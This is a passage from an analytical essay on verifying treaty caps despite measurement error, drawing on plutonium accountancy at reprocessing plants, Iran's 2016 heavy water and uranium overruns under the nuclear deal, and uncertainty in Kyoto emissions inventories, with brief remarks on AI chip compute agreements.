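If the result is negative, the score goes back to zero. The allowance k, here 0.3 kg, keeps harmless errors from accumulating. An alarm goes off when the score passes a fixed level, here 4 kg. Suppose the monthly MUFs are 0.9, −0.4, 1.6, 0.8, 1.3, 0.2 and 1.7 kg. The monthly scores are then 0.6, 0, 1.3, 1.8, 2.8, 2.7 and 4.1 kg, so the alarm goes off in the seventh month, although no single MUF came near 2.63 kg.

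With these settings, the test raises a false alarm about once in eight years on average, and detects a loss of two thirds of a kilogram a month after about ten months. A larger k would detect big losses sooner and small ones later. No single test is best for every pattern of loss, so a diverter who knows which test the agency uses can choose the pattern it detects worst. Running several tests at once catches some of the patterns that a single test would miss, but it also causes more false alarms unless the agency raises the alarm levels.

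### Near-real-time accounting

Tests of this kind need frequent balances. A plant that handles 8 tonnes a year processes about 154 kg a week. A 1 percent error on that amount is about 1.5 kg, and the smallest loss that would be detected 95 percent of the time is about 5 kg. Miller calculated that weekly inventories would meet the 8 kg goal for abrupt losses even at a large plant. But Lyman points out that a full inventory takes about a week, including the cleaning, so a plant that did one every week would have no time left for production.

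In near-real-time accounting, the operator instead uses instruments, samples and computer models to estimate, daily or weekly, the plutonium in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. The verifier then looks for trends in the resulting MUFs. *The Role of Near-Real-Time Accounting in International Safeguards for Reprocessing Plants*, an early paper by Hakkila, Dietz and Shipley of the Los Alamos laboratory, suggested that this method, combined with conventional accounting, might meet the IAEA's expected goals.

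Later estimates were less optimistic. In 1984 Avenhaus and colleagues calculated that the method could lower the detectable loss by up to a factor of ten, which still left 15 to 30 kg at a large plant. A 1985 study by Gupta and colleagues at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in Germany put the limit at about 17 kg for abrupt losses and, using Page's test, 24 kg for protracted ones. The designers of Thorp, a large British plant, aimed for a standard deviation of 6.7 kg in the yearly balance after washing out the equipment, and warned that they might not achieve it. Multiplying this by 3.29 gives a detectable loss of 22 kg. These figures are far below 263 kg but still two to four times the significant quantity.

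Systematic error limits what frequent measurement can achieve. If the weekly errors at the 8-tonne plant were independent, their total after a year would have a standard deviation of only 11 kg. If they all came from the same bias, it would be 80 kg, the same as with a single annual balance. European laboratories set themselves targets of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percent for the systematic error in measuring the plutonium concentration in tanks. At 0.2 percent, the bias alone would leave 16 kg of uncertainty over a year, however often the operator took readings. A loss would then have to be at least 53 kg to be caught 95 percent of the time. But IAEA experts acknowledged in 1993 that biases of more than 1 percent persisted in some measurements of solutions.

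A verifier can reduce the bias by averaging the MUFs from a period when nobody is removing material, then subtracting that average from later results. Somebody has to guarantee that nothing was removed during that period. An operator could also secretly add and remove material during it to make the plant's normal errors look larger than they are, which would widen the tolerance band for years afterwards. The IAEA planned to compare suspiciously large errors with those at similar plants, but few such plants exist.

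In 2001 Thorp's operator and Euratom, the European inspectorate, called near-real-time accounting at the plant fully operational. A pipe there later leaked 190 kg of dissolved plutonium, more than 23 significant quantities, over several months. Nobody noticed until March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and confirming it took another month. The plant's accountants saw the first sign of trouble, before any safety alarm went off. Lyman therefore credits the accounts with finding the leak, but concludes that the claim about near-real-time accounting was a bluff.

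The leak may not be a fair test of every part of the system. It occurred at a tank where the plant takes its first measurement, so it showed up in the comparison with the shippers' estimates, which are less accurate than later measurements. But no one was trying to hide it, which should have made it easier to find than a diversion.

### What seals and cameras can add

The IAEA uses seals, cameras and other monitoring alongside the material balance. Its glossary calls accountancy a measure of fundamental importance and describes the other tools as complements to it. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container since the last measurement, and a camera can show whether anything has left a store. Process monitoring tracks liquids as they move between tanks, so inspectors can compare what the plant is doing with what the operator declared.

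When IAEA officials have maintained that inspectors can safeguard large plants, they have pointed to statistical methods such as near-real-time accounting. Seals, cameras and process monitoring add a separate obstacle, because a diverter has to get the plutonium out physically as well as hide the loss in the accounts. Early in the process, 8 kg is dissolved in about 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive liquid. Near the end it fits into 30 to 40 litres, but by then it is in an area that inspectors can watch more closely. They also check the plant's design during construction, looking for pipes that could bypass the measuring points. (This is hard to do completely, since a large plant has more than 1,000 openings in its radiation shielding.)

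Suppose the cameras and seals at the 8-tonne plant have a 90 percent chance of revealing an 8 kg removal, independently of the balance. The balance, with its 6 percent chance of an alarm, then raises the combined chance of detection only to 90.6 percent. Nearly all the protection would come from the cameras and seals, which are supposed to complement the balance. The 90 percent is also an assumption. Inspectors can calculate the error of a balance, but how well a camera works depends on whether the diverter has thought of a way around it.

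The two kinds of evidence are also less independent than this calculation assumes. According to the IAEA's glossary, if a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors ultimately resolve the matter by measuring the material. This works well for a sealed can of plutonium powder, but for liquid in the process area it again leaves an uncertainty of many kilograms.

The Japanese government responded to concerns about MUF by pointing to seals and surveillance. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a group critical of nuclear power, replied in *Data*, its page on Japan's plutonium stocks, that the material balance remained the core of the system and that yearly MUFs below 8 kg could add up to more over several years. Both points are right within limits, since surveillance can make a diversion much harder but cannot show that a plant's accounts are accurate to within 8 kg.

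Lyman's account of Rokkasho raises a more serious difficulty for an agreement between rivals. The designers of its inspection system named open and full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator as the most important reason for their success. A state planning a diversion would presumably cooperate less than Japan did. To save money, the IAEA also shared a laboratory there with the operator, which created a risk of tampering. Lyman had seen no report claiming that the system could meet the IAEA's detection goals.

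The agency may also allow itself more than the usual one month to detect a diversion of separated plutonium if it has concluded that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This leaves inspectors more time for harder cases, but the extra time allowed then depends partly on an earlier judgement of the country, which may be out of date by the time a diversion starts.

Better methods have been available in theory for decades. Governments and the agency have not adopted them because the industry opposes intrusive inspections, states worry about their sovereignty, and the improvements cost money, according to a press release about a study of these plants by the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas (NPPP 2014). The project recommended that countries stop expanding reprocessing, because inspectors could not adequately safeguard more plants of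 this kind.

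## Small overruns of Iran's heavy water and uranium caps

The IAEA's inspectors did work closer to compute verification in Iran than at Tokai, because in Iran they had to compare a measured stock with a cap well above zero. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to restrict its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal took effect on 16 January 2016. It capped Iran's stocks of heavy water and enriched uranium, and neither cap had a tolerance band.

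### The text of the two caps

*Annex I*, the text of the nuclear measures published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), contains both caps. For 15 years, the uranium cap was fixed at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. The IAEA also expresses this cap as 202.8 kg of uranium alone. Iran had to dilute or sell anything above the cap. Russian fuel for Russian-supplied reactors and other finished fuel that met certain conditions did not count.

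The wording on heavy water is looser. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and used fuel from reactors that run on it can be a source of plutonium for weapons. Iran had to offer for export any heavy water beyond its needs, which "are estimated to be 130 metric tonnes" until a rebuilt reactor at Arak started up, and 90 tonnes after that. Read literally, this allowed Iran to hold a surplus while it waited for a buyer. Reuters called the figure a "soft limit", according to a summary of Murphy (2016), *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit*.

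In practice the parties treated 130 tonnes of heavy water as a cap. The Joint Commission (2016), the body of participating governments that supervised the deal, required Iran to move any excess abroad before the deal took effect, even if it had no buyer. The IAEA then checked Iran's stock against the 130-tonne figure in its quarterly reports.

Iran had to declare its heavy water stock and production, and inspectors could visit the plant to check. They converted heavy water of other purities into the equivalent amount of nuclear-grade water. For uranium, they had instruments that measured enrichment continuously and electronic seals that reported their status.

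The IAEA's reports give the heavy water stock to a tenth of a tonne, without an error margin. If the measurement had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percent, or 0.13 tonnes, a stock of exactly 130 tonnes would produce a reading of 130.1 or more about 22 percent of the time.

### The overruns of February and November 2016

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, predicted that Iran would probably exceed the uranium cap, because it would have to accumulate enough for a commercial shipment before it could export any. Heavy water posed the same problem. Iran's plant had a nominal output of 16 tonnes a year, so a 20-tonne shipment took 15 months to produce. To export 20 tonnes at a time without exceeding the 130-tonne cap, Iran would have had to start each cycle with 110 tonnes. The Joint Commission's decision let it start with 130 tonnes while the plant was still running.

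Inspectors found the first overrun a month later, on 17 February 2016, when they measured 130.9 tonnes of heavy water. They had already sealed 20 tonnes for export. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), the first of its quarterly reports under the deal, gives the figure and the shipment date but does not call the excess a violation.

The second overrun was easier to foresee. Inspectors measured 126.5 tonnes on 30 August, according to the IAEA, and 130.0 on 25 October. On 2 November the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, raised the matter with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. The stock was 130.1 tonnes on 8 November, and the next day the IAEA received a letter from Iran with a plan to export five tonnes. Iran soon added another six tonnes to the plan.

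| | February 2016 | November 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reading | 130.9 tonnes | 130.1 tonnes |
| Excess over the cap | 0.7% | 0.08% |
| Amount sealed for export | 20 tonnes, before the reading | 11 tonnes, four to five days after the reading |
| Shipment left Iran | 24 February | 19 November |
| IAEA verified the quantity shipped | 21 April | 6 December |

The last row of the table became a point of dispute. FDD's *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran’s Heavy Water* (2016), a brief from a Washington think tank critical of the deal, objected that the IAEA had reported the February overrun as cured before verifying the amount shipped. That was true when the IAEA published its report, but inspectors had measured and sealed the 20 tonnes before shipment, and Iran needed to export only 0.9 tonnes to return to the cap. The agency had also verified the quantity a week before the brief appeared,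 though it published this only in its next quarterly report (2016). In November it reported that the stock was below 130 tonnes only after inspectors had checked the 11 tonnes at their destination.

### A trivial lapse or a test of the limit

American officials treated the first overrun as trivial. One said that the excess was under a tonne and that Iran "made no effort to hide anything", according to a Reuters report quoted by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, February 26* mentioned the overrun but concluded that Iran was meeting its obligations. The other governments made no major criticism either, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune.

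Amano was less relaxed about the second overrun. Space War's *UN watchdog chides Iran on nuclear deal* reports that he told the IAEA's board such situations "should be avoided in future" to maintain confidence in the deal.

Critics saw the overruns as a pattern, and David Albright and Andrea Stricker expected Iran to keep exceeding the cap to make money. Both worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that had stayed neutral on whether to implement the deal. In *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (Albright and Stricker, 2016), they note that the US Department of Energy had bought 32 tonnes of Iranian heavy water, and that for several months the plant had produced at a rate of more than 25 tonnes a year instead of the expected 16. After the second overrun, the institute's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* said that Iran was at least "pushing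 the envelope" of compliance.

It is hard to believe that the second overrun was an accident. Iran knew its own production, had already exceeded the cap once, and announced an export only after the reading of 130.1 tonnes. But it also seems to have tried to stop at the cap. The stock grew by 3.5 tonnes in the eight weeks before 25 October, or about 0.9 tonnes every two weeks. In the next two weeks it grew by only 0.1 tonnes, or at most 0.2 allowing for rounding, so Iran had presumably slowed the plant or shut it down.

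Iran most likely exceeded the cap because it used the whole allowance, kept no guard band and expected the other parties to tolerate a small excess. It had little to gain from the extra water. The rebuilt Arak reactor needed only 60 to 70 tonnes, so being 0.1 or 0.9 tonnes above the 130-tonne cap would not have brought Iran closer to a weapon.

The location of the water mattered more than either overrun. Iran shipped the 11 tonnes to Oman, where it could store heavy water under its own control until it found a buyer. In February 2017 it had 124.2 tonnes at home, below the cap. The Institute for Science and International Security added the 11 tonnes held abroad and got 135.2, 4 percent above the cap. Both figures are correct, and the dispute was about whether the cap applied to all the heavy water Iran owned or only the heavy water inside its borders. The Joint Commission's decision supports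 the second reading.

### Uranium left in pipes and waste

The uranium cap had a different problem, because inspectors could not weigh all the uranium. A plant at Isfahan had converted enriched hexafluoride into oxide powder. When Iran stopped using the plant under the deal, some uranium remained in its pipes and tanks.

In February 2016 the IAEA's count included 20 to 40 kg of uranium that Iran said it could recover from equipment at Isfahan. By the summer, Albright and Stricker put the amount in the equipment at roughly 100 to 200 kg. Russia's envoy in Vienna, Vladimir Voronkov, told TASS in July that the uranium discovered in pipes and other devices exceeded the 300 kg limit. In November the IAEA reported that Iran's stock had not exceeded the cap. It was still discussing with Iran how much uranium was in the equipment, so it presumably used a provisional figure.

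The Joint Commission left some such material out of the count. When the parties concluded the deal, Iran had more than 100 kg of solid and liquid waste containing low-enriched uranium. In its first decision, in January 2016, the commission classed the uranium in the remaining waste as "unrecoverable", according to RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016). An official told Albright and Stricker that Iran would otherwise have been over the cap on the day the deal took effect.

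A year later, the Joint Commission (2017) set a physical test for the uranium stuck in equipment at Isfahan. Iran would flush the equipment with depleted uranium, which contains less of the fissile isotope than natural uranium, until the output was no more enriched than natural uranium. Once the IAEA had verified this, the uranium still inside no longer counted toward the cap. Iran had to dilute the output to the level of natural uranium. Neither the output nor the uranium in the equipment counted during the flushing, for up to 120 days. The exemption would hold only if Iran did not build or operate any facility able to recover the stuck uranium for 15 years from the start of the deal.

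By 18 February 2017, the exemption had removed 99.9 kg from the count, leaving an official stock of 101.7 kg, according to a summary of Murphy (2017), *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Halves After Flirting with Limit*. If both figures refer to the weight of uranium alone, the total without the exemption would have been 201.6 kg, 1.2 kg below the cap of 202.8 kg. An error of little more than 1 percent in the estimate for the equipment could then have determined whether Iran complied. The operator of the Tokai fuel plant had measured the powder in its equipment only to within about 15 percent.

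A tolerance band of a few percent would have covered a small error in that estimate, but the material amounted to half the cap, so the band could not have covered the difference between counting it and leaving it out.

### Concessions made in private

The deal's rules kept the Joint Commission's work confidential unless the commission decided otherwise. The Obama administration told Congress about the main decisions in confidence. The public learned of them in September 2016 from Albright and Stricker, who relied on unnamed officials. Reuters could not verify the claims, according to The Forward's *U.S. Made ‘Secret’ Concessions To Secure Iran Nuclear Deal*, and the administration dismissed them.

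Albright and Stricker argued that the secrecy let Iran weaken the deal one exemption at a time without public scrutiny, and that Iran would probably move to break the cap whenever the commission refused an exemption. They also disputed that the uranium was unusable. They wrote that separating it from waste is usually straightforward chemistry, and that a government in a crisis might put far more effort into this than would make commercial sense.

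The commission argued that Iran could not recover the material, so it should not count toward a cap meant to slow the building of a bomb. Albright and Stricker acknowledge in *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper* that supporters of the deal also thought the pair had exaggerated the importance of the exemptions. The 2017 decision supported the commission's case better than the label "unrecoverable" alone had, because inspectors could check the flushing themselves. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material* warned that the mixing might be incomplete and that Iran could reverse it with a suitable facility. The ban on such a facility would not restrain a government that had decided to build a bomb, but building the facility might give the other parties some warning.

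The complaint about secrecy is more convincing. The Wisconsin Project's *The Real Problem with Iran's Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy* judged the exemptions themselves minor. Bauer and Clawson (2017), in *More Information Is Needed to Evaluate Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, thought one could defend them as minor and justified, but asked why, in that case, the parties had left them out of the public text.

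On 23 December 2016 the IAEA published eight of the commission's documents, which confirmed that the commission had made concessions on uranium and heavy water. Iran's foreign ministry put documents on its website the same day, to counter what the state news agency called baseless reports (IRNA's *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions*, 2016). The commission's next decision, on the Isfahan plant, was public within two days. Nothing in the earlier decisions seems to have needed almost a year of secrecy, and by the time they were published, the leak had made routine accounting questions look like favours to Iran.

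### The announced overruns of 2019

Donald Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would leave the deal. On 8 May 2019, Iran said it would stop observing some of its commitments, citing two paragraphs that it said gave it the right to do so, according to the IAEA (2021). Iran openly exceeded the uranium cap in July 2019. On 16 November it told the IAEA that it had also passed 130 tonnes of heavy water, and inspectors measured 131.5 tonnes the next day (IAEA, 2019).

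That excess was 1.2 percent, not much more than in February 2016, and a tolerance band of 2 percent would have covered it. But Iran was deliberately reducing its compliance in stages after the United States had withdrawn, and it wanted the other parties to notice. It is therefore hard to tell from the size of an overrun whether a party still intends to comply. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments altogether, and the IAEA (2025) reports that it can no longer monitor the country's heavy water.

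### Slack granted case by case

Deciding each case as it arose had advantages. Two overruns of under one percent did not end the deal in its first year. The Joint Commission could also respond to facts the drafters had not known, such as the amount of uranium in the Isfahan pipes, and attach conditions that fitted them. Iran, like the weapons designers under the nuclear test limit, had no published margin to aim for. A tolerance band of 1 percent would have covered both overruns of 2016, but Iran might then have let its heavy water stock rise to 131.3 tonnes.

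The main drawback was that nobody could predict the outcome. The commission normally decided by consensus, with one vote for each participant (EEAS's *Annex IV*), so a single government could block an exemption. Reuters was already asking in November 2016 whether the incoming Trump administration would be as tolerant as its predecessor. Governments that might have wanted to refuse were also under pressure, because by the time the question of the waste came up, refusing would have put Iran in breach on the first day or delayed the whole deal. A breach allowance agreed in advance, like the one for nuclear tests, does not put the other side under that pressure.

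The drafters could have foreseen some of these cases. They knew that Iran would export heavy water in large lots, and could have excluded from the cap any amount that inspectors had sealed for export, provided it left the country within, say, 30 days. The February stock would then have counted as 110.9 tonnes, which was within the cap. The November stock would still have been over, because Iran had not set any aside for export when inspectors measured it. A cap on AI chips would need a similar rule for chips that a party has sold but not yet shipped.

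## Emission cuts smaller than the error in national inventories

The IAEA reported Iran's heavy water to a tenth of a tonne. Governments know their greenhouse gas emissions far less exactly, because nobody measures most of them directly. In the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, industrialised countries accepted limits that differed from their past emissions by only a few percent. For many of them, the error in the national total was at least as large as the promised change.

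Each country's limit for 2008 to 2012 was a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The EU had to cut by 8 percent, and Japan and Canada by 6. Russia, Ukraine and New Zealand had to stay at their base-year level, while Australia could emit 8 percent more and Iceland 10 percent more. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, writes the methods governments use to calculate emissions. According to its *Good Practice Guidance and Uncertainty Management in National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (2001), the uncertainty in a developed country's total for a single year could be around 20 percent.

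### Where the error comes from

Officials calculate most of a national inventory by multiplying an amount of activity, such as the tonnes of coal burnt or the number of cattle, by an emission factor, which is the average emission per tonne or per animal. They know both numbers well for carbon dioxide from fuel, but the emission factor for nitrous oxide, much of which comes from farm soils, may be wrong by half or more.

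*Preparatory Signal Detection for Annex I Countries under the Kyoto Protocol* (Jonas, Nilsson and colleagues, 2004) reproduces the estimates that EU governments had published by 2003. The table gives 95 percent ranges, and its last column shows how the EU countries divided their joint cut of 8 percent.

| Country and year | All gases | Carbon dioxide | Methane | Nitrous oxide | Permitted change by 2008–12 |
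|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1997 | ±8.9% | ±2.1% | ±47% | ±86% | −13% |
| Finland, 2001 | −5 to +6% | −4 to +6% | −19 to +20% | −33 to +40% | 0 |
| Ireland, 2000 | ±11% | under ±2% | not given | not given | +13% |
| Netherlands, 2000 | ±4% | ±3% | ±25% | ±50% | −6% |
| United Kingdom, 2001 | ±13% | ±2.2% | ±14% | ±204% | −12.5% |

A small part of an inventory can account for most of its error. Carbon dioxide made up two thirds of Ireland's emissions, and carbon dioxide and methane together made up 85 percent. The Irish government knew that combined amount to within 4 percent. If the errors were independent, the remaining 15 percent, nearly all of it nitrous oxide, accounted for more than 10 of the 11 percentage points of uncertainty in the total. Better fuel statistics would have barely reduced that total uncertainty.

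The uncertainty ranges are themselves rough. The British government put the uncertainty in its nitrous oxide figure at four times the Dutch estimate, but the two countries' soils are unlikely to differ that much. Much of the gap probably reflects how cautious the experts were. Jonas and colleagues suspected that the Finnish and Dutch uncertainty estimates for methane and nitrous oxide were too low.

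### Level and trend

A country's total for one year has a *level uncertainty*, and the change between two years has a *trend uncertainty*, which can be much smaller. If an emission factor for cattle is a third too high one year, it is probably a third too high the other year too, so most of the error cancels when officials subtract one total from the other. Systematic error therefore does little harm here as long as it stays the same, whereas it caused a lot of trouble in measuring nuclear tests and plutonium.

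Suppose that a country's emissions fall from 100 units to 92, and that each figure is known to within 5 percent. The errors are then 5 units and 4.6 units. If r is the correlation between them, the error in the change is

√(5² + 4.6² − 2 × r × 5 × 4.6).

With independent errors (r = 0), the change is 8 ± 6.8 units. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 8 ± 3.1. If each figure is known only to within 10 percent, the two results become 8 ± 13.6 and 8 ± 6.1. With that much error, someone who treated the errors as independent could not tell whether emissions had fallen, while someone who knew about the correlation could be fairly confident that they had.

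Published figures also show less uncertainty in the trend than in the level. Ireland put the uncertainty in its trend from 1990 to 2000 at 5 percent, less than half the uncertainty in its level. The British government estimated that its emissions had fallen by 10 to 15 percent from 1990 to 2001, although it knew the 2001 level only to within 13 percent. The estimated range for the fall was still too wide to establish whether the country had already made its 12.5 percent cut.

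Jonas and colleagues object to relying on the trend. In their view, a trend figure shows how certain the difference between two estimates is, but not whether the change can be distinguished from the error in the emissions themselves. They are concerned with how much reaches the atmosphere, so an error shared by both estimates matters. A country that reports a fall from 100 to 92 might actually have gone from 120 to 110.4.

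The trend is still the more relevant figure for judging compliance with a percentage cut, because that country did cut by 8 percent. But the correlation is assumed, since nobody can observe the errors. The assumption could fail if a country switched from a source it measured well to one it measured badly, or if it changed its method for only one of the two years.

### Verification time

Jonas and colleagues thought negotiators should have asked, before choosing the targets, how long a promised change in emissions would take to become detectable. They call this period the *verification time*, the number of years until the change in emissions exceeds the uncertainty in the current level.

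A cut of 8 percent spread evenly over the 20 years from 1990 to 2010 amounts to 0.4 points a year. If the error stays at 5 points, the change exceeds it after 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 years. Jonas and colleagues instead keep the error at a fixed percentage of emissions, so that it shrinks as emissions fall. For a cut, their formula is

T = 20 × ρ / (δ + δ × ρ),

where ρ is the relative uncertainty and δ is the promised cut. With ρ at 5 percent and δ at 8 percent, T is 11.9 years. With ρ at 15 percent, it is about 33 years, so the change would not have become visible until long after the treaty's deadline.

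By the same reasoning, a country that exactly met its target could show a visible change by the deadline only if its uncertainty was no more than δ / (1 − δ). That limit is 8.7 percent for a cut of 8 percent and 5.3 percent for a cut of 5 percent. Jonas and colleagues expected most countries to have uncertainties of 5 to 10 percent or more, and concluded that most could not meet this condition.

That conclusion is a little unfair to the EU, because it applies the 8 percent target to every member. The governments had agreed to divide the target among themselves, and Britain's share was a cut of 12.5 percent. That cut would have been detectable at any uncertainty below 14.3 percent, and Britain estimated its uncertainty at 13 percent. The Austrian and Dutch cuts would also have been detectable. Finland only had to keep its emissions level, so there was no change to detect, however precise its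 inventory.

The test has a weakness as a treaty rule because it measures how much emissions change. A country that promises to hold its emissions steady gets an infinite verification time, however well it keeps the promise. A country that is allowed to increase its emissions passes more easily the more they grow. Jonas and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding growth in this way goes against the purpose of the protocol. Compliance with a cap on a level depends on how far the measured value is from the cap, not on the change since an earlier year.

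### Undershooting

Their second proposal, *undershooting*, addresses that distance by requiring a country to report emissions below its target by a margin tied to the uncertainty in its inventory. This amounts to a compulsory guard band. A country that reports emissions exactly at its target has about an even chance of really being above it, and they calculate how much further the country must cut to reduce that risk.

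The extra cut, as a share of base-year emissions, is approximately

U = 2 × (1 − 2α) × (1 − δ) × ρ,

where α is the accepted risk that true emissions exceed the true target. For a target of 8 percent, an uncertainty of 7.5 percent and no accepted risk, U is 2 × 0.92 × 0.075, or 13.8 points. The country would have to report a cut of 21.8 percent to be sure of a real cut of 8. The table gives the results for other cases, along with the verification time for the original target.

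| Uncertainty in the inventory | Years until a cut of 8% over 20 years is visible | Reported cut needed for a 10% risk | Reported cut needed for no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6 | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| 7.5% | 17 | 19.0% | 21.8% |
| 15% | 33 | 30.1% | 35.6% |
| 30% | 58 | 52.2% | 63.2% |

These margins are so large partly because the calculation adds the uncertainty in the base year to the uncertainty at the end, as if both errors could take their worst values at once. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, a country with an uncertainty of 7.5 percent needs a reported cut of about 14 percent, instead of 19, for a 10 percent risk.

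Correlation reduces the margin much further. *Comparison of preparatory signal analysis techniques* (Jonas, Gusti and colleagues, 2009) includes it in the formula, using a value of 0.75, which the paper describes as typical of the uncertainties countries reported. The required cut in the same example is then 10.7 percent for a 10 percent risk and 11.4 percent for no risk. The extra burden has fallen from 11 points to less than 3, although the inventory is no more accurate. Negotiators who adopted such a rule would have had to agree on the correlation as well as the uncertainty, and their choice of correlation would have moved the target by more than the original cut.

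The comparison also covers a milder approach by Gillenwater, Sussman and Cohen, who would have raised each country's reported emissions by a percentage before comparing them with the target. In the version that Jonas and colleagues tested, a country required to cut emissions had to show only, with a chosen level of confidence, that they had not risen above the base year. At 90 percent confidence and an uncertainty of 15 percent, a country with an 8 percent reduction target would have added about 1 percent to its reported figure. A country allowed to hold steady or grow would have added 9.8 percent, because its target was not below its base-year emissions and so left no gap to absorb the error. The first country's addition is small because the test gives confidence only that its emissions fell, not that they fell by 8 percent.

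### Who would have paid

Under either kind of margin, a country with an uncertain inventory has to cut more or has fewer spare emission units to sell to others. The burden would have been heaviest for countries with a lot of farming or poor statistics. Some of this is reasonable, since a government can reduce its margin by measuring better. But it cannot do much about the uncertainty caused by microbes in its soils, which would have added to the burden on farming countries.

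Undershooting would also have done almost nothing to even out the original targets. With an uncertainty of 7.5 percent and an accepted risk of 30 percent, a country with an 8 percent target would have had to cut its emissions by 13.5 percent, while Australia could still have increased its emissions by 1.5 percent. Jonas and colleagues attribute the original differences to political bargaining and concede that adding an undershooting requirement to such unequal targets would be hard to justify.

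They tried to fix this by combining undershooting with verification time. Each country would have to make a cut large enough to detect before it could sell any surplus. At an uncertainty of 15 percent, the smallest detectable cut is 13 percent, so a country with an 8 percent target would have to cut another 5 percentage points before it could sell anything. They admitted that this would in effect nullify the agreed targets, and they did not consider it realistic.

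Governments adopted none of these proposals, partly because the first version was not published until 2004, seven years after negotiators had settled the targets. Data were also scarce. Countries were encouraged but not required to report uncertainties, and most of the 15 EU members had not published a full quantitative estimate by 2003.

A margin based on self-reported uncertainty would also have given governments a reason to underestimate that uncertainty. Many of these estimates rest on expert judgement, which outsiders find hard to check. In the table above, at a 10 percent risk, a country that persuaded reviewers that its uncertainty was 2.5 percent instead of 7.5 percent would have reduced its required cut from 19.0 to 11.7 percent. Countries that made honest and cautious estimates would have faced larger cuts. Any compute agreement that based a developer's margin on the developer's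 own error estimate would have the same flaw.

### Review and adjustment

The parties to the protocol chose to regulate how emissions were calculated and did not regulate the uncertainty. The rules appear in the *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (UNFCCC, 2006), which records the decisions from their first meeting, held in Montreal under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). Teams of outside experts reviewed each country's inventory every year. If an estimate was missing or a government had not followed the IPCC's methods, the team could make an "adjustment" and use its own figure instead.

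The government had several chances to avoid an adjustment. The reviewers had to send it a list of problems within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date, and it then had six weeks to explain or submit a better estimate. If that didn't resolve the problems, the reviewers had eight weeks to calculate an adjustment and the government had four weeks to respond. A government that still disagreed could take the matter to the protocol's Compliance Committee. For the calculation, the reviewers usually had to start with the IPCC's simplest standard method, and they were told not to spend long looking for national data that the government had not supplied.

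They then multiplied the result by a "conservativeness factor", which depended on how uncertain that kind of estimate normally was.

| Normal uncertainty of the estimate | Factor for emissions in the base year | Factor for emissions in 2008–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 10 to 30% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 30 to 50% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 50 to 100% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

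Both columns put the country at a disadvantage, because a lower base-year figure shrinks its allowance and a higher figure for the later years uses up more of it. For example, if the reviewers reject a country's figures for nitrous oxide from farm soils and make their own estimate of 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for both the base year and 2010, the factors change these to 3.65 and 6.85 million tonnes. The accounts would then show an 88 percent increase in emissions that had not changed.

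The factors come from the 25th and 75th percentiles of the uncertainty range. If the range is right, there is still a one-in-four chance that true emissions in 2008–12 were higher than the adjusted figure. That is much less strict than the 10 percent risk in the undershooting example, but strict enough to make a government prefer its own estimate to the reviewers'. An adjustment could also never help the country, so if the reviewers found that a government had overstated its 2010 emissions, they could not lower the figure.

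The factors applied only to estimates that were missing or badly prepared. Britain could keep a nitrous oxide estimate with an uncertainty of 204 percent if it had followed the approved method. The IPCC's standard emission factors therefore worked rather like counting rules. A government that multiplied its number of cattle by the agreed factor had done what the treaty required, whatever the cattle actually emitted. This made it possible to judge compliance without determining true emissions, and gave countries little opportunity to argue about measurement error in their own favour.

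### The numerical thresholds

Adjustments put missing emissions back into the accounts, but the parties also wanted a way to deal with governments whose inventories were persistently poor. UNFCCC decisions from the same meeting set five tests. A country failed its reporting requirements, and could lose the right to take part in emissions trading, if:

- its inventory was more than six weeks late
- it left out a source that had made up 7 percent or more of its emissions
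- adjustments raised its total by more than 7 percent in any one year
- the yearly percentages added up to more than 20 over the whole period
- reviewers had to adjust the same important source, making up at least 2 percent of emissions, three years running

The fifth test did not apply to a country that had asked for help with the problem before 2008 and was receiving it.

The 20 percent test was meant to catch small errors that recur. A country whose total needed raising by 6 percent every year would never have failed the single-year test, but after four years its percentages would have added up to 24. The cumulative tests for missing plutonium also catch small, recurring discrepancies, but the 20 percent test is simpler because it needs no estimate of how the errors are distributed.

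A government whose figures needed raising by exactly 4 percent in each of the five years would still have reached the threshold of 20 without exceeding it. But it would not have gained any emissions if the reviewers found the problem, because each adjustment counted in full against its emissions limit, with the conservativeness factor on top. The thresholds determined only when poor reporting led to a further sanction. Because the adjustments and the sanction were separate, the parties could be lenient about the quality of an inventory without allowing any extra emissions.

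### A limit with no tolerance band

The protocol had no tolerance band for the emissions themselves. At the end of the period, the Compliance Committee applied shared risk, comparing the adjusted total directly with the country's allowance. Before a case went ahead, the committee had to check that the question was not "de minimis". The rules give no figure for this, just as the superpowers never defined a "slight" breach of the nuclear test limit.

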